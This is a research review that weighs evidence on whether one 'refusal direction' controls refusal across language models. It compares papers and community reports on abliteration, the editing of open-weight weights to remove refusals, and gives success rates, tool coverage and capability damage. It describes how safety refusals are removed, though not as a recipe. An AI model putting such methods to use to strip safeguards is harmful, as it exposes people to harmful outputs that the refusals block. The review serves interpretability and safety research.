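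Researchers who count only models that refuse harmful requests before any intervention have to state how often a model must refuse, and on which prompts. Arditi and colleagues report that, without intervention, 95% of Llama-3 8B's replies to harmful requests contained a refusal phrase. Son and colleagues, who used a language model as the judge, report that the same model refused 21.35% of the requests in AdvBench, another public collection of harmful prompts. Llama-3 8B would therefore meet a 90% minimum by the first measurement but miss even a 25% minimum by the second.

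### Adding languages in which the model seldom refuses

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) shows how a conclusion can change when cases with few refusals are added to the sample. The study used only one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so its results are about differences between languages and apply to differences between models only by analogy.

Ivanova retested a 2025 finding by Wang and colleagues. By her account, they took refusal directions from English, German, Chinese and Thai and found that each worked almost perfectly in the other languages they tested. All four source languages were "safety-aligned", meaning the models reliably refused harmful requests in them. Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, which have far less text and software available for training models. She removed the direction taken from each source language in turn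 and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests.

| Language of the requests | Before | English direction removed | Belarusian removed | Bashkir removed | Tajik removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | 93.2% | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 43.9% | 71.9% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 89.5% | 72.2% | 88.6% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 84.6% | 92.0% |

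Removing the English direction ended nearly all refusals in every language, but removing the Bashkir direction barely changed refusals in English. Wang and colleagues could not have found this asymmetry if they had used only source languages in which all the models refused reliably.

The high figures in the lower rows are misleading, because the model already complied with most harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova corrects for this by dividing the change in compliance by the room left for a change:

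$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}.$$

A value of 1 means the intervention ended all remaining refusals, and 0 means it had no effect. The English direction scores about 0.89 on Tajik. The Bashkir direction scores 0.01 on English and −1.30 on Bashkir itself, where the model refused more often after the removal.

Ivanova concludes that neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction reliably affects refusal in any language she tested. Her figures mostly support this for Bashkir, but the conclusion is too strong for Tajik. By the same formula, the Tajik direction scores about 0.30 on English and 0.63 on Belarusian. Ivanova counts the Belarusian direction's score of 0.56 on Tajik as successful transfer.

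The weak results have several possible causes. The model refuses only about one harmful request in eight in Bashkir, so the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts contains little refusal. Ivanova also relied on machine translation, which she checked using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and she was least confident in the Bashkir text. She compared the directions at the layer that suited English, although the Bashkir direction resembled the English one most at later layers. Bashkir may well have a usable direction that this procedure missed.

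She also ran the addition test on these languages. Adding the English direction lowered compliance with harmful requests from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse far more often in both languages than it normally does, which the removal test alone could not have shown.

### Sixteen models, eight outcomes, three baselines

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) is the survey that covers the most models. Abliteration is the open-weight community's name for editing a model's weights so that it no longer expresses a refusal direction. Young applied four public abliteration tools to 16 chat models of about 7 to 15 billion parameters.

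Young includes all 16 models only in the first stage of his study, where he reports whether the tools ran on each one. For eight, he reports how many of 100 harmful requests the edited model still refused and how far the edit changed its other behaviour. For three, he compares scores on standard ability tests before and after the edit. For a fourth, he reports scores only from after the edit.

Young measures the change in other behaviour by the KL divergence between the original model's probabilities $P$ for the first token of its reply and the edited model's probabilities $Q$, averaged over 100 harmless prompts:

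$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

The divergence is 0 when the two models give identical probabilities. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the edited model gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.23. Young treats values below 0.1 as excellent and values above 1.0 as a significant shift.

| Model | Refusals left per 100 | KL divergence | Ability tests before and after |
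|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 2 | 0.076 | No |
| DeepSeek-7B-chat | 16 | 0.043 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 16 | 0.317 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.056 | No |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 0.210 | No |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 25 | 0.248 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 1.646 | No |
| StableLM-2-12B | 54 | 1.605 | No |

Each of the eight results comes from a single run of the same tool, and Young's own check suggests that his phrase-based scoring overstates refusals. But the results vary too widely to be explained by the sampling of prompts alone. The 95% interval is about 1 to 7 refusals per 100 prompts for Zephyr and 44 to 63 for StableLM.

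Young calls the eight models "representative" without giving a rule for choosing them. In his abstract, he attributes the smaller samples to the limits of the tools, but the tool behind these results ran on all 16 models. The real reason may be the limited computing budget he mentions elsewhere. Leaving models out only for that reason would not bias the survey, but readers can't tell whether he did so.

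The missing eight also differ systematically from the models with reported outcomes, all of which had some form of preference training. The eight include both Gemma models and all five models that Young lists as fine-tuned without preference training. These labels are uncertain, because Young lists Gemma-7B as fine-tuned only, while Arditi and colleagues list it under preference optimisation.

One way to handle the missing outcomes is to work out the best and worst cases. Suppose an edit counts as successful if it leaves 25 refusals or fewer. Six of the eight reported models meet that standard. The success rate across Young's full sample could therefore be anywhere from 38% (6 of 16), if all the missing models failed, to 88% (14 of 16), if they all succeeded.

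Young's broader conclusions also depend on a few models. He finds a strong correlation (0.87) between the refusals left after the edit and the KL divergence, and takes this as support for his hypothesis that some models resist the edit on both measures. Without Qwen2.5-7B and StableLM-2-12B, the correlation across the other six models is only about 0.31.

The ability test results depend on one model in the same way. With the tool that produced the outcomes above, scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 4.47 percentage points for DeepSeek, 0.15 for Mistral and 18.81 for Yi, an average of 7.81. Without Yi, the average fall would have been 2.31 points. Young's statement that mathematical reasoning is the ability most sensitive to these edits therefore rests largely on Yi.

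Young says that Zephyr's low refusal count after the edit is consistent with his hypothesis that a model with preference training alone is easier to edit, though he adds that one such model isn't enough to confirm it. He doesn't report how often any of the eight models refused before the edit. He also describes Zephyr's developers as having trained it without explicit safety considerations, so it may have refused few requests to begin with. If so, its 2 remaining refusals are weak evidence of the edit's effect. StableLM's 54 refusals are also hard to interpret, because without a baseline they could represent a large reduction or none.

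### When the software ran but the finding is unknown

Young's results for all 16 models concern whether the software worked. The four tools ran on between 5 and 16 of the models. That makes 64 combinations of tool and model, of which 41 succeeded, and the 23 gaps have different causes:

- In 10, a tool depended on a software library that did not support the model.
- In 7, Young did not test the combination.
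- In 3, the tools could not handle the architecture of the one model that is not a transformer, the standard design for language models.
- In 3, the tool ran into a failure.

Young converts the totals into coverage rates, which range from 31% to 100%. For two of the tools, untested combinations lower the rate just as failures would.

A run counts as successful if the tool finished and produced an edited model, whether or not the model's refusals fell. One tool's run on StableLM counts as a success even though the edited model still refused 54 of 100 harmful requests. A failed run is not evidence that a model lacks a refusal direction, because the software may be incompatible with the model.

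Young's 16 models can't all be added to the 13 of Arditi and colleagues as further confirmations, because Young gives no refusal figures for eight of them. One of those eight, Gemma-7B, is also already among the 13 and would be counted twice. Adding all 16 would appear to cut the upper bound on the failure rate from 21% to about 10%.

### Kinds of model missing from these samples

These four papers provide little evidence on large models. The only tested models with more than 15 billion parameters are Yi 34B, Llama-2 70B, Llama-3 70B and Qwen 72B, all in the original study. None of the papers covers proprietary models.

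Young notes that his sample has no mixture-of-experts models, which split part of each layer into many modules and use only a few of them for each token. None of the other three papers presents a test of such models, and none of the four presents a separate test of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Both designs could plausibly matter, because different modules may contribute to refusal on different prompts, and a reasoning model produces many more tokens in which it could switch between complying and refusing. Young's survey includes one non-transformer, Falcon-Mamba-7B, which is among the models for which he reports a successful run but no outcome.

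The four samples also leave out models trained specifically to resist abliteration, and some evidence suggests that abliteration works less well on them. Young cites a 2025 study in which Abu Shairah and colleagues trained models to give longer refusals. By his account, this spread the refusal signal over more tokens and cut abliteration's success rate from 70–80% to below 10%. A survey that included several such models could report a much higher failure rate than a survey of only ordinary chat models, even if both used the same procedure.

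## Failures that go unreported and failures reported by the open-weight community

A model can be missing from a paper because the researchers never tried it, or because they tried it, failed and left it out. The file-drawer problem is the loss of evidence when researchers publish their successes but not their failures. Robert Rosenthal used that name in a 1979 psychology paper, which *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) cites. Rosenthal was concerned with whole studies that went unpublished, but researchers can also leave failures out of the list of models in a single paper.

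### How many hidden failures would matter

Suppose a team tries a procedure for finding refusal directions on ten models, and it works on seven. If the paper describes only those seven, readers see a success rate of 100% instead of 70%. They will also underestimate the uncertainty. Seven successes in seven are compatible with a failure rate of up to 35%, by the same 95% bound that gave 21% for 13 models. With all ten results, the bound would be 61%.

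If a paper reports $s$ successes and omits $h$ failures, the success rate among attempted models is

$$\frac{s}{s+h}.$$

This falls below 80% once $h$ is greater than $s/4$. For 13 reported successes, that takes four hidden failures.

| Hidden failures | Models attempted | Success rate | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 100% | 21% |
| 1 | 14 | 93% | 30% |
| 2 | 15 | 87% | 36% |
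| 3 | 16 | 81% | 42% |
| 4 | 17 | 76% | 46% |

The bounds again assume that the models are independent random draws, so they are probably too low. Unreported failures affect smaller studies even more. Several papers on refusal report tests of only three models, and if all three are successes, one unreported failure lowers the success rate to 75%.

There is no evidence that Arditi and colleagues dropped a model. Their list gives some reason to think they didn't, because it appears to include every size of chat model then available in each of its five families. A team that dropped awkward results one at a time would be unlikely to end up with complete families, so any hidden failure would probably involve a whole family. If the team had left out two failed families, the success rate would be five families out of seven, or 71%. Readers can't rule this out without a list of every model the team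 attempted, because the paper would report the same 13 successes whether the team attempted 13 models or 17.

These figures concern how often a procedure works, and the share of models that contain a refusal direction could be higher.

### How often failures reach print

Nobody appears to have counted the refusal experiments that go unpublished, but counts from other fields suggest there could be many. Some psychology journals accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues, who found positive results in 44% of 71 papers accepted this way, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers. Unpublished failures may not explain the whole gap, because researchers may use this process mainly for riskier ideas.

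In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), McGreivy and Hakim examined a random sample of articles that use machine learning to solve a class of equations from physics. Of the 232 abstracts that mentioned any positive or negative result, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative ones. Some of these articles may describe failures in the main text, but someone who read only the abstracts would rarely see a failure mentioned.

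Some researchers on refusal do publish failures. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) describes attempts to remove refusals in one subject area from 24 models. It reports the largest reduction achieved on each, including models where nothing changed. The reduction was 22.8 percentage points for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, and 0.0 points for Mistral-Large, which has 123 billion. The paper warns against treating a zero as proof of good safety training, since a model might either withstand the edit or represent the subject too crudely for the edit to have a target.

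### Five kinds of failure

Many more failures appear outside papers. Hobbyists and independent researchers try abliteration on new open-weight models soon after release and post the results on forums, personal sites and model cards (the description pages published with the weights). They use "failed" for at least five different outcomes, some of which reveal more than others about how a model refuses.

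| What happens | Does it bear on the mechanism of refusal? |
|---|---|
| The software does not run | No |
| The search finds no effective direction | Yes, against the claim that one procedure works everywhere, but only weakly against the claim that a direction exists |
| Refusals remain after the edit | Yes, if the implementation is sound and the model refused often beforehand |
| Refusals return after a later change | Only if the edit itself survived the change |
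| The model loses other abilities | Yes, on whether the direction serves refusal alone |

In Young's 2025 survey of abliteration tools, results were most often missing because the software did not run. This reflects what the programmer had time to support.

**The search finds no effective direction.** The best-documented case is in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), a later study of ten models. An automated search tried 100 settings of the difference-in-means method on Gemma-4-31B. The best setting within the search's limits left the model refusing 90.1% of 972 harmful prompts, slightly more than the 89.3% it refused before the edit. Two other direction-based methods cut the same model's refusal rate to 67.8% and 40.4%, so the failed search alone would have wrongly suggested that the model has no refusal direction.

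*The most-jailbroken open Gemma 4 model is the one that fits* describes one public script applied to Gemma 4 models of several sizes. The smallest model still refused most harmful prompts after the edit, and the edit had the largest effect on a middle-sized one. Refusals may have remained because the edit was too weak, the model had other routes to refusal, or later layers compensated for the missing component.

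**Refusals return after a later change.** This is informative about the model only if the change left the edit intact. One independent evaluator found that two small edits to a Gemma 4 model worked while they remained in a separate file, but merging them into the model's weights at lower precision rounded them away. A test of the merged version would have shown refusals again only because the edits were gone. Llama-2 70B is more informative. Arditi and colleagues' edited version complied with most harmful requests without a system prompt, but with very few once they restored the default prompt. The edit was still in the weights, so the system prompt must have caused refusals in some way that the edit didn't block.

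**The model loses other abilities.** An edit that leaves a model unable to write coherently also ends its refusals, but milder side effects are more informative. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compares original and edited versions of one Gemma and one Qwen model on a task that involves betting on whether something will go up or down. The editor, software and prompt were the same for both models. Both edited models bet on a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 and 7.4 percentage points, but the edit made the Gemma model less confident and the Qwen model more confident. Because the same person edited both models, the opposite changes in confidence probably reflect a difference between the models. They are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the edited direction carries only refusal.

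Some reports that look like failures involve models that the procedure could not test. In *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, Leung (2026) tried to reproduce the original experiment on Gemma 3 1B, which refused only about 40% of harmful prompts before any intervention. Leung had decided beforehand that a model must refuse at least half of them for the test to count, and therefore reported that the procedure could not test this model. Leung then moved to Qwen2.5-1.5B, where removing the direction lowered refusals from 100% to 0%, while removing a random vector of the same size left them at 100%. A less careful post might have listed the Gemma model as resistant or left it out.

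### Seven small models

The most direct community challenge to the single-direction result is *Refusal Structure Across Models*, an independent researcher's write-up that also appeared as a forum post. It applies one procedure to seven models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Another language model scored the replies for compliance and coherence.

| Model | Highest compliance after removing one direction | In Arditi and colleagues' list? |
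|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | about 96% | No |
| Qwen-1.8B | about 90% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | about 90% | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 80% | No |
| Phi-3-mini | about 39% | No |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 21% | No |
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 15% | No |

The researcher concludes that the last two models spread refusal over several directions. As a partial test, the researcher removed four directions at once from Llama-3.2-1B, and compliance rose from 21% to 36%. This shows that the one direction wasn't enough, but it is weaker evidence that several are, since the model still didn't comply with most requests. Removing four directions also disturbs a model more than removing one, and the post reports no comparison with four random directions.

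Size doesn't explain the pattern, because the two smallest Qwen models responded strongly and the slightly larger Llama-3.2-3B hardly responded at all. The right-hand column fits the results better, since the procedure worked well on both models from the original list but on only two of the five others. Hidden failures in the original study would produce a pattern like this, but so would newer models that refuse in a different way, or a procedure that the researcher first got working on Qwen-1.8B and that suited some models better than others. Seven models are too few to tell these explanations apart.

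### Opposite results on one model

Professional researchers also disagree about whether the procedure fails. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that no single direction removes refusal from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers tried three directions. One from the end of the prompt reversed 4% of refusals, and one from the last token of the model's written reasoning reversed none. Removing the third, an average over all of that reasoning, ended 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent.

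*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports nearly the reverse for the same model. GPT-OSS-20B refused 93.4% of 487 harmful prompts before the intervention. Removing a direction from the end of the prompt reduced this to 7.0%, and removing one from the written reasoning reduced it to 3.5%. Incoherent output is unlikely to explain the drop. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it was unfinished or scored low on a measure of how useful it was to someone seeking harm, so nonsense should have raised the refusal rate.

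The two studies used different prompts, measures and methods of choosing a direction, so it isn't clear which difference explains their conflicting results. The 2025 result carries more weight because, if it is right, GPT-OSS-20B has a working refusal direction that the 2026 team failed to find. The 2026 result would then show only that the direction is harder to find than the 2025 result suggests. Either way, the 2026 claim that "no single direction" works is broader than the three directions the study describes.

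A reader who saw only one of these papers would misjudge how settled the matter is. Failures can also mislead a reader who sees no other results.

### Twelve edits of one model

Comparisons that hold the model constant give the clearest evidence that it matters who does the editing. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* compares 12 published edits of one Google model. The evaluator gave the original and every edited copy the same 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. A language model then judged each full reply, including the written reasoning.

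Ten of the 12 are full abliterations, and their compliance rates ranged from 45.8% to 89.8%, compared with 21.0% for the original model. Sampling error with 400 requests is only a few percentage points, and all ten started from the same weights, so the 44-point spread has to come from the edits. If only the least effective one had existed, people might well have concluded that Gemma 4 resists abliteration.

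The damage varied just as much. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the ten edits lowered scores by 2.0 to 17.2 points. The amount of refusal removed doesn't explain the variation, since two copies with nearly equal compliance, 67.0% and 68.8%, lost 17.2 and 3.1 points.

Parts of the design are better than in many papers. The evaluator gives the counts behind the percentages and separates wrong answers from unfinished ones. One edited copy, for example, scored 66.9% on school mathematics problems, against 82.0% for the original, but it failed to finish its reasoning on 24% of the problems. On those it finished, it scored 88.0%, and the original scored 88.7%. The edit made the model more likely to leave problems unfinished, with little sign that it had become worse at arithmetic.

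The sample is less satisfactory because it contains only published edits, which the evaluator chose by popularity and recency. Abliterlitics chose edits the same way when it compared 23 edits of a smaller Gemma 4 model. Neither sample includes attempts that their makers abandoned, so the full range of outcomes is probably wider than 45.8% to 89.8%. The test also includes 100 requests about copyright, and the original model already complied with 56 of them. The overall compliance rates therefore partly reflect requests that the model didn't reliably refuse before it was edited.

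### Claims that a family resists

Practitioners often generalise from their own attempts to a whole model family. Maxime Labonne, who publishes edited open-weight models, wrote in his notes on Gemma 3 27B that he found Gemma 3 "much more resilient" to abliteration than Qwen 2.5 and similar models. He tried "a few recipes" before settling on one, but he gives no refusal rates for the comparison. The notes describe an edited model that he went on to publish, so his remark is better read as a report of extra effort than of failure.

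Other evidence on Gemma is mixed. The original procedure worked on the first-generation Gemma models. For Gemma 2, Young cites two reports that editing out a single direction did little and one that it was enough. He also cites reports that the difference-in-means method fails on Gemma 3, which is consistent with Labonne's experience. These results suggest that the simplest method is unreliable on several generations of Gemma, but they don't support a claim about the whole family.

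A developer of abliteration software makes the broader claim that direction-based edits increasingly fail on the newest models. The developer was introducing an alternative method and so had an interest in the claim being true. Young tested the claim on five pairs of models, each an earlier and a later release from the same developer. The table shows the later model's refusal rate minus the earlier model's, in percentage points.

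| Pair | Before any edit | After direction-based edits (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 |
| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 |

In the OLMo pair, direction-based edits left many more refusals on the newer model, although the two original models had refused at almost the same rate. The newer model also kept more refusals in both Qwen pairs, but it had refused more by about the same amount before the edits. The Gemma difference depends on the one failed edit and becomes −1.1 points without it. The developer's claim therefore fits OLMo but doesn't hold for newer models in general. A test on a single pair could have confirmed or rejected it, depending on whether that pair was OLMo or Mistral.

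### A poor implementation or a resistant model

People usually respond to a report of failure by saying that the person who reported it did the work badly. Evidence from Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS-20B shows that this suspicion is often fair. But if people dismiss every failure as incompetence and accept every success, nothing can refute the single-direction claim. Anyone who blames a failure on incompetence therefore needs a test that could prove that explanation wrong.

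Such a test needs two comparisons. The first runs the same implementation, unchanged, on a model known to respond. The second runs several independent implementations on the model that seems to resist, with the same prompts and scoring.

| Same implementation on a responsive model | Other implementations on the resistant model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Any result | The implementation is faulty |
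| Works | At least one works | The first implementation does not suit this model |
| Works | All fail | The model differs from the responsive one |

Other implementations can help settle whether one direction controls refusal only if they also remove a single direction. Success with a different type of edit shows that the refusals can be removed, but not how the model produces them. Even if every implementation fails, a better search might still find a direction that works, though each further independent failure makes that less likely.

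The seven-model write-up makes only the first comparison. Its procedure worked on Qwen-1.8B and Gemma-2B, so the code was probably sound, but the write-up did not test a second implementation on the two Llama models where the procedure failed. Gemma-4-31B at least partly fits the middle row of the table, because difference-in-means failed on it but other direction-based methods worked.

Olmo-3.1-32B is the strongest candidate for a model that really differs. Young's three direction-based methods left it refusing between 42% and 68% of harmful prompts, compared with between 4% and 34% for its predecessor. He also checked whether a flaw in the implementation could explain this difference. Both OLMo models, like both of the large Gemma models, rescale each module's output in a way that makes direction-based edits incomplete. Correcting one method for this reduced the gap between the OLMo models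 only from 61.4 to 57.0 points, so the flaw explained little of it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* adds a different type of evidence by tracing which parts of OLMo-3 contribute to refusal and finding that the contributions are spread out.

The question remains open because each result comes from one run, and an edit that doesn't rely on a direction reduced Olmo-3.1's refusals to 10.8%. One of the three methods removes several directions, so only two test the strict single-direction claim. Young also computed the directions for every search from the same prompts, and the choice of prompts can make a search fail, as Petrov found when matching harmless prompts to harmful ones by topic.

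In 2026, a forum user applied similar reasoning to capability damage. A popular edited copy of Qwen3.5-27B had lost several points on TruthfulQA. Its maker had picked a direction by rule of thumb without testing alternatives, and the user predicted, before running any tests, that this caused about 75% of the loss. The user then made a second copy by searching among candidate directions and tested both copies alongside the original.

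The original answered 40.3% of the questions correctly, the crude copy 34.5% and the careful copy 35.3%. Better selection recovered only about an eighth of the loss. The two copies differed by six of the test's 817 questions, which could easily be chance. The careful copy refused none of 39 harmful prompts and the crude copy refused seven, so the careful copy did not keep its abilities by leaving more refusals in place.

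The user concluded that most of the loss is intrinsic to abliterating this model. This is slightly too strong, because both copies used the same basic method and a different one might have caused less loss. On Gemma 4 12B, where the edits were more varied, the loss depended heavily on who had made them. The experiment does show that this particular carelessness wasn't the cause. It is also persuasive because the user wrote down a prediction, got it badly wrong and published the result anyway.

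### How much weight community reports can bear

Community reports cover far more models than the academic literature, and sooner. Papers on refusal usually test a handful of models, often a year or more after release. One person ran the comparison of 12 edits on a single consumer graphics card, using about 165 hours of computing time over three and a half weeks.

People edit the models they want to use, so the community's reports mostly cover well-known families in sizes that fit on a home computer. Evaluators who then select models by popularity narrow the sample further. An unpopular model may have no reports at all, and their absence is not evidence about how it refuses.

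There is also no common protocol. Leung set a threshold in advance and included a random control, but others aren't required to. One post may count stock phrases in 39 replies, while another may use a language model to judge 400. A claim that a model "resists" may rest on one evening's attempt, and readers often can't find out how many settings the person tried.

Someone who publishes an edited model wants it to look successful. Young examined a model card that advertised 0 refusals in 100 prompts for an edited Qwen3.8-27B. He ran the same method twice with the same default settings and got 59 and 63 refusals. His runs may have differed in some way he didn't identify, so this doesn't show that the claim was false, but it does show that users shouldn't expect the advertised figure. Someone promoting a new method, by contrast, gains from reports that the old one fails. Labonne's remark about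 Gemma 3 seems more credible partly because he had little to gain from admitting the work was difficult.

Academic attempts to remove refusal are not necessarily more competent than public ones. Young scored eight publicly available edited models with his own prompts and judge, and four of them refused less than the best version he had made from the same original. For two of the newer originals, his best versions still refused 14.0% and 10.8% of harmful prompts, while the public ones refused 1.4% and 0.7%, respectively. He therefore treats his own figures as upper limits on how much refusal must remain.

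Researchers should therefore treat the community's reports of success and failure differently. Anyone can easily check a success by testing the edited model on fresh prompts, and one confirmed success refutes the claim that the model can't be edited. A failure reported without controls can't establish that a model resists editing, but it can help researchers choose which models to try next. A paper that omits a model with several such failure reports should explain why.

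## How settings chosen for each model affect the finding

The refusal direction that a paper reports for a model is the best candidate found in a search over layers and token positions, and researchers usually repeat this search for every model they test. One team may fail to find a refusal direction in a model where another team succeeds because the two used different settings.

### A search with three limits

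Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the request, so Arditi and colleagues had 160 candidate vectors to choose from. For Llama-3 70B they had 400. Generating and checking full replies for each candidate would have taken too long, so they scored candidates by the first token of the reply. Let $P$ be the total probability that the model gives to tokens that typically open its refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot". The score is the log-odds of a refusal,

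$$\log\frac{P}{1-P},$$

which is 0 when the model is as likely to open with a refusal as with anything else. They averaged this score over 32 harmful prompts with the candidate removed, and over 32 harmless prompts with it added. The winner was the candidate whose removal gave the lowest score on the harmful prompts, provided it met three conditions:

- Adding the vector had to bring the average score on harmless prompts above 0. This rules out vectors that can stop refusals but can't cause them.
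- Removing the vector had to change the model's probabilities on harmless prompts by a KL divergence of less than 0.1. This rules out vectors that the model also needs for other things.
- The vector had to come from the first 80% of the layers. Activations near the end of the stack are close to a choice of the next word, so removing a vector there might stop the model from writing "I" without affecting whatever led it to refuse.

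The limit of 0 has a natural meaning because it marks even odds. The other two limits, 0.1 and 80%, are round numbers. The description of the rule gives a reason for each condition, but not for choosing these limits over, say, 0.05 and 75%.

### How close the winners came to the limits

The paper gives the location and scores of the winning direction for all 13 models.

| Model | Depth | Token position, from the end | Score when added (must exceed 0) | KL divergence (must be below 0.1) |
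|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 63% | 1 | 1.641 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 7B | 53% | 1 | 1.107 | 0.069 |
| Qwen 14B | 58% | 1 | 1.606 | 0.014 |
| Qwen 72B | 78% | 1 | 1.885 | 0.034 |
| Yi 6B | 63% | 5 | 1.968 | 0.046 |
| Yi 34B | 62% | 1 | 1.865 | 0.069 |
| Gemma 2B | 56% | 2 | 6.709 | 0.067 |
| Gemma 7B | 50% | 1 | 6.851 | 0.091 |
| Llama-2 7B | 44% | 1 | 5.941 | 0.073 |
| Llama-2 13B | 65% | 1 | 2.794 | 0.092 |
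| Llama-2 70B | 26% | 1 | 5.191 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3 8B | 38% | 5 | 7.681 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3 70B | 31% | 5 | 0.126 | 0.021 |

The four directions that come from less than halfway through the layers are all from Meta's models. Several of the selected directions only just met the selection criteria. Gemma 7B and Llama-2 13B were under the KL limit at 0.091 and 0.092, but these are averages over 32 prompts, so another sample might have put either model over it. The direction for Qwen 72B comes from layer 62, and the last layer the rule allowed was 63. For Llama-3 70B, the score after adding the direction was 0.126, which corresponds to a probability of about 53% that the reply opens with a refusal. Llama-3 8B's score corresponds to a probability of more than 99.9%.

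From these figures, one can work out which winners a stricter limit would have disqualified.

| Change to one limit | Winners disqualified |
|---|---|
| KL limit lowered from 0.1 to 0.09 | 2 (Gemma 7B, Llama-2 13B) |
| KL limit lowered from 0.1 to 0.05 | 8 |
| Score when added raised from 0 to 1 | 1 (Llama-3 70B) |
| Score when added raised from 0 to 2 | 7 (Llama-3 70B and every Qwen and Yi model) |
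| Depth limit lowered from 80% to 75% | 1 (Qwen 72B) |

If stricter limits disqualified a model's winning candidate, the next candidate might work almost as well, and the paper would then have reported the same success at a different location. It might also be that no other candidate would have passed. Looser limits could change the results too, because a candidate that the original limits excluded may have scored better than the winner. That could happen in any of the 13 models, including those whose winners are far from every limit. The paper doesn't report what happens when the limits change, so readers can't tell which of these outcomes would have been common.

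### What fresh test prompts protect

Arditi and colleagues tested the direction they selected for each model on new prompts, so their claim that each model has a refusal direction doesn't depend on where they set the selection limits. Different limits might have led them to miss a working direction, but couldn't have made an ineffective one work on the new prompts.

Testing on fresh prompts can't establish that the direction sits in the same place in every model. Suppose that removing the direction from layer 12 gives a score of −9.7 and removing the one from layer 20 gives −9.6. The rule selects layer 12, but it could easily have selected layer 20 with a slightly different set of 32 prompts. Both directions would pass a test on fresh prompts, so the test can't show that the reported location was close to arbitrary.

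They also don't make the strength of the effect comparable between models. Llama-3 70B has more than four times as many layers as Gemma 2B, so the search had more than four times as many chances to find a strong direction in it. The limits also matter more in some models than in others. If the KL limit excluded a stronger candidate in Gemma 7B but none in Qwen 14B, the limit would account for part of any difference in strength between the two.

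Some evidence suggests that a location can be more stable than in the invented example. *COSMIC* (2025) proposes another rule for choosing among candidate directions. In one check, adversarial system prompts made the models refuse every prompt used for selection, including harmless ones. The rule still chose the original layer and token position in 10 of 12 cases. However, the check did not change the candidate directions, and all the results come from one rule.

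### Twelve copies of one model

A harder check is to compare models that should be nearly identical. Trott argues that researchers need such a baseline before they compare families, and Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) partly provide one in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with three one-billion-parameter models that had the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. They then ran the same safety training on each model four times, with a different seed each time, to produce 12 models.

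Each model complied with between 80% and 98% of plainly harmful requests when its own refusal direction was removed, so the claim that such a direction exists holds for all 12. But the selected token positions ranged from the last to the seventh from last, so models with the same architecture, data and safety training differed at least as much in token position as the five families that Arditi and colleagues tested. A difference in selected position between a Llama and a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that the families differ.

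Chang and colleagues also show how the choice of location can decide a study's conclusion. They asked why two copies of a model with different pretraining seeds give in to different jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a refusal. If the refusal direction is responsible, the copy whose activation on a given prompt extends further along its own refusal direction should refuse that prompt more often. They measured how closely the models followed this pattern, having decided in advance how to interpret the result. A value of at least 0.5 would mean that the difference between copies "runs through" the refusal direction, 0.3 to 0.5 that it does so "partly", and anything lower that the explanation lies "elsewhere".

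| Where they measured the activations | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's own selected layer and position | 0.102 | Elsewhere |
| Layer 11, second-to-last token, in every model | 0.362 | Partly |
| Layers 11 to 15, last token, in every model | 0.58 to 0.62 | Runs through |

All three conclusions came from the same 12 models. Choosing a location separately for each model, the usual practice in refusal research, gave the lowest value, probably because it often means comparing two models at different token positions. Using each model's best location may therefore be a poor way to compare models, even if it works well for showing that a direction exists.

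The values at the last token came from an exploratory search, so on their own they could reflect cherry-picking. To address this, the researchers registered layer 13 and the last token as their choice before they had data from the next set of models, which covered 24 other training datasets. Across 72 new pairs of models, the value was 0.575 at layer 13, compared with 0.306 at layer 11.

The choice of layer also changed how different the collections appeared. Their values ranged from 0.437 to 0.701 at layer 13, but from −0.042 to 0.511 at layer 11. A team that looked only at layer 11 might have concluded that the training data strongly affects what the refusal direction does.

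Changing a setting can also change which model fails without changing how many fail. In another experiment, the researchers translated a refusal direction from one pretraining run into models from another by fitting a rotation between their activations. The translated direction met their criterion in 11 of 12 models. When they rescaled the activations before fitting the rotation, it again succeeded in 11 of 12, but a different model failed. If they had used only one version, readers might have looked for something about the failing model that explained the result.

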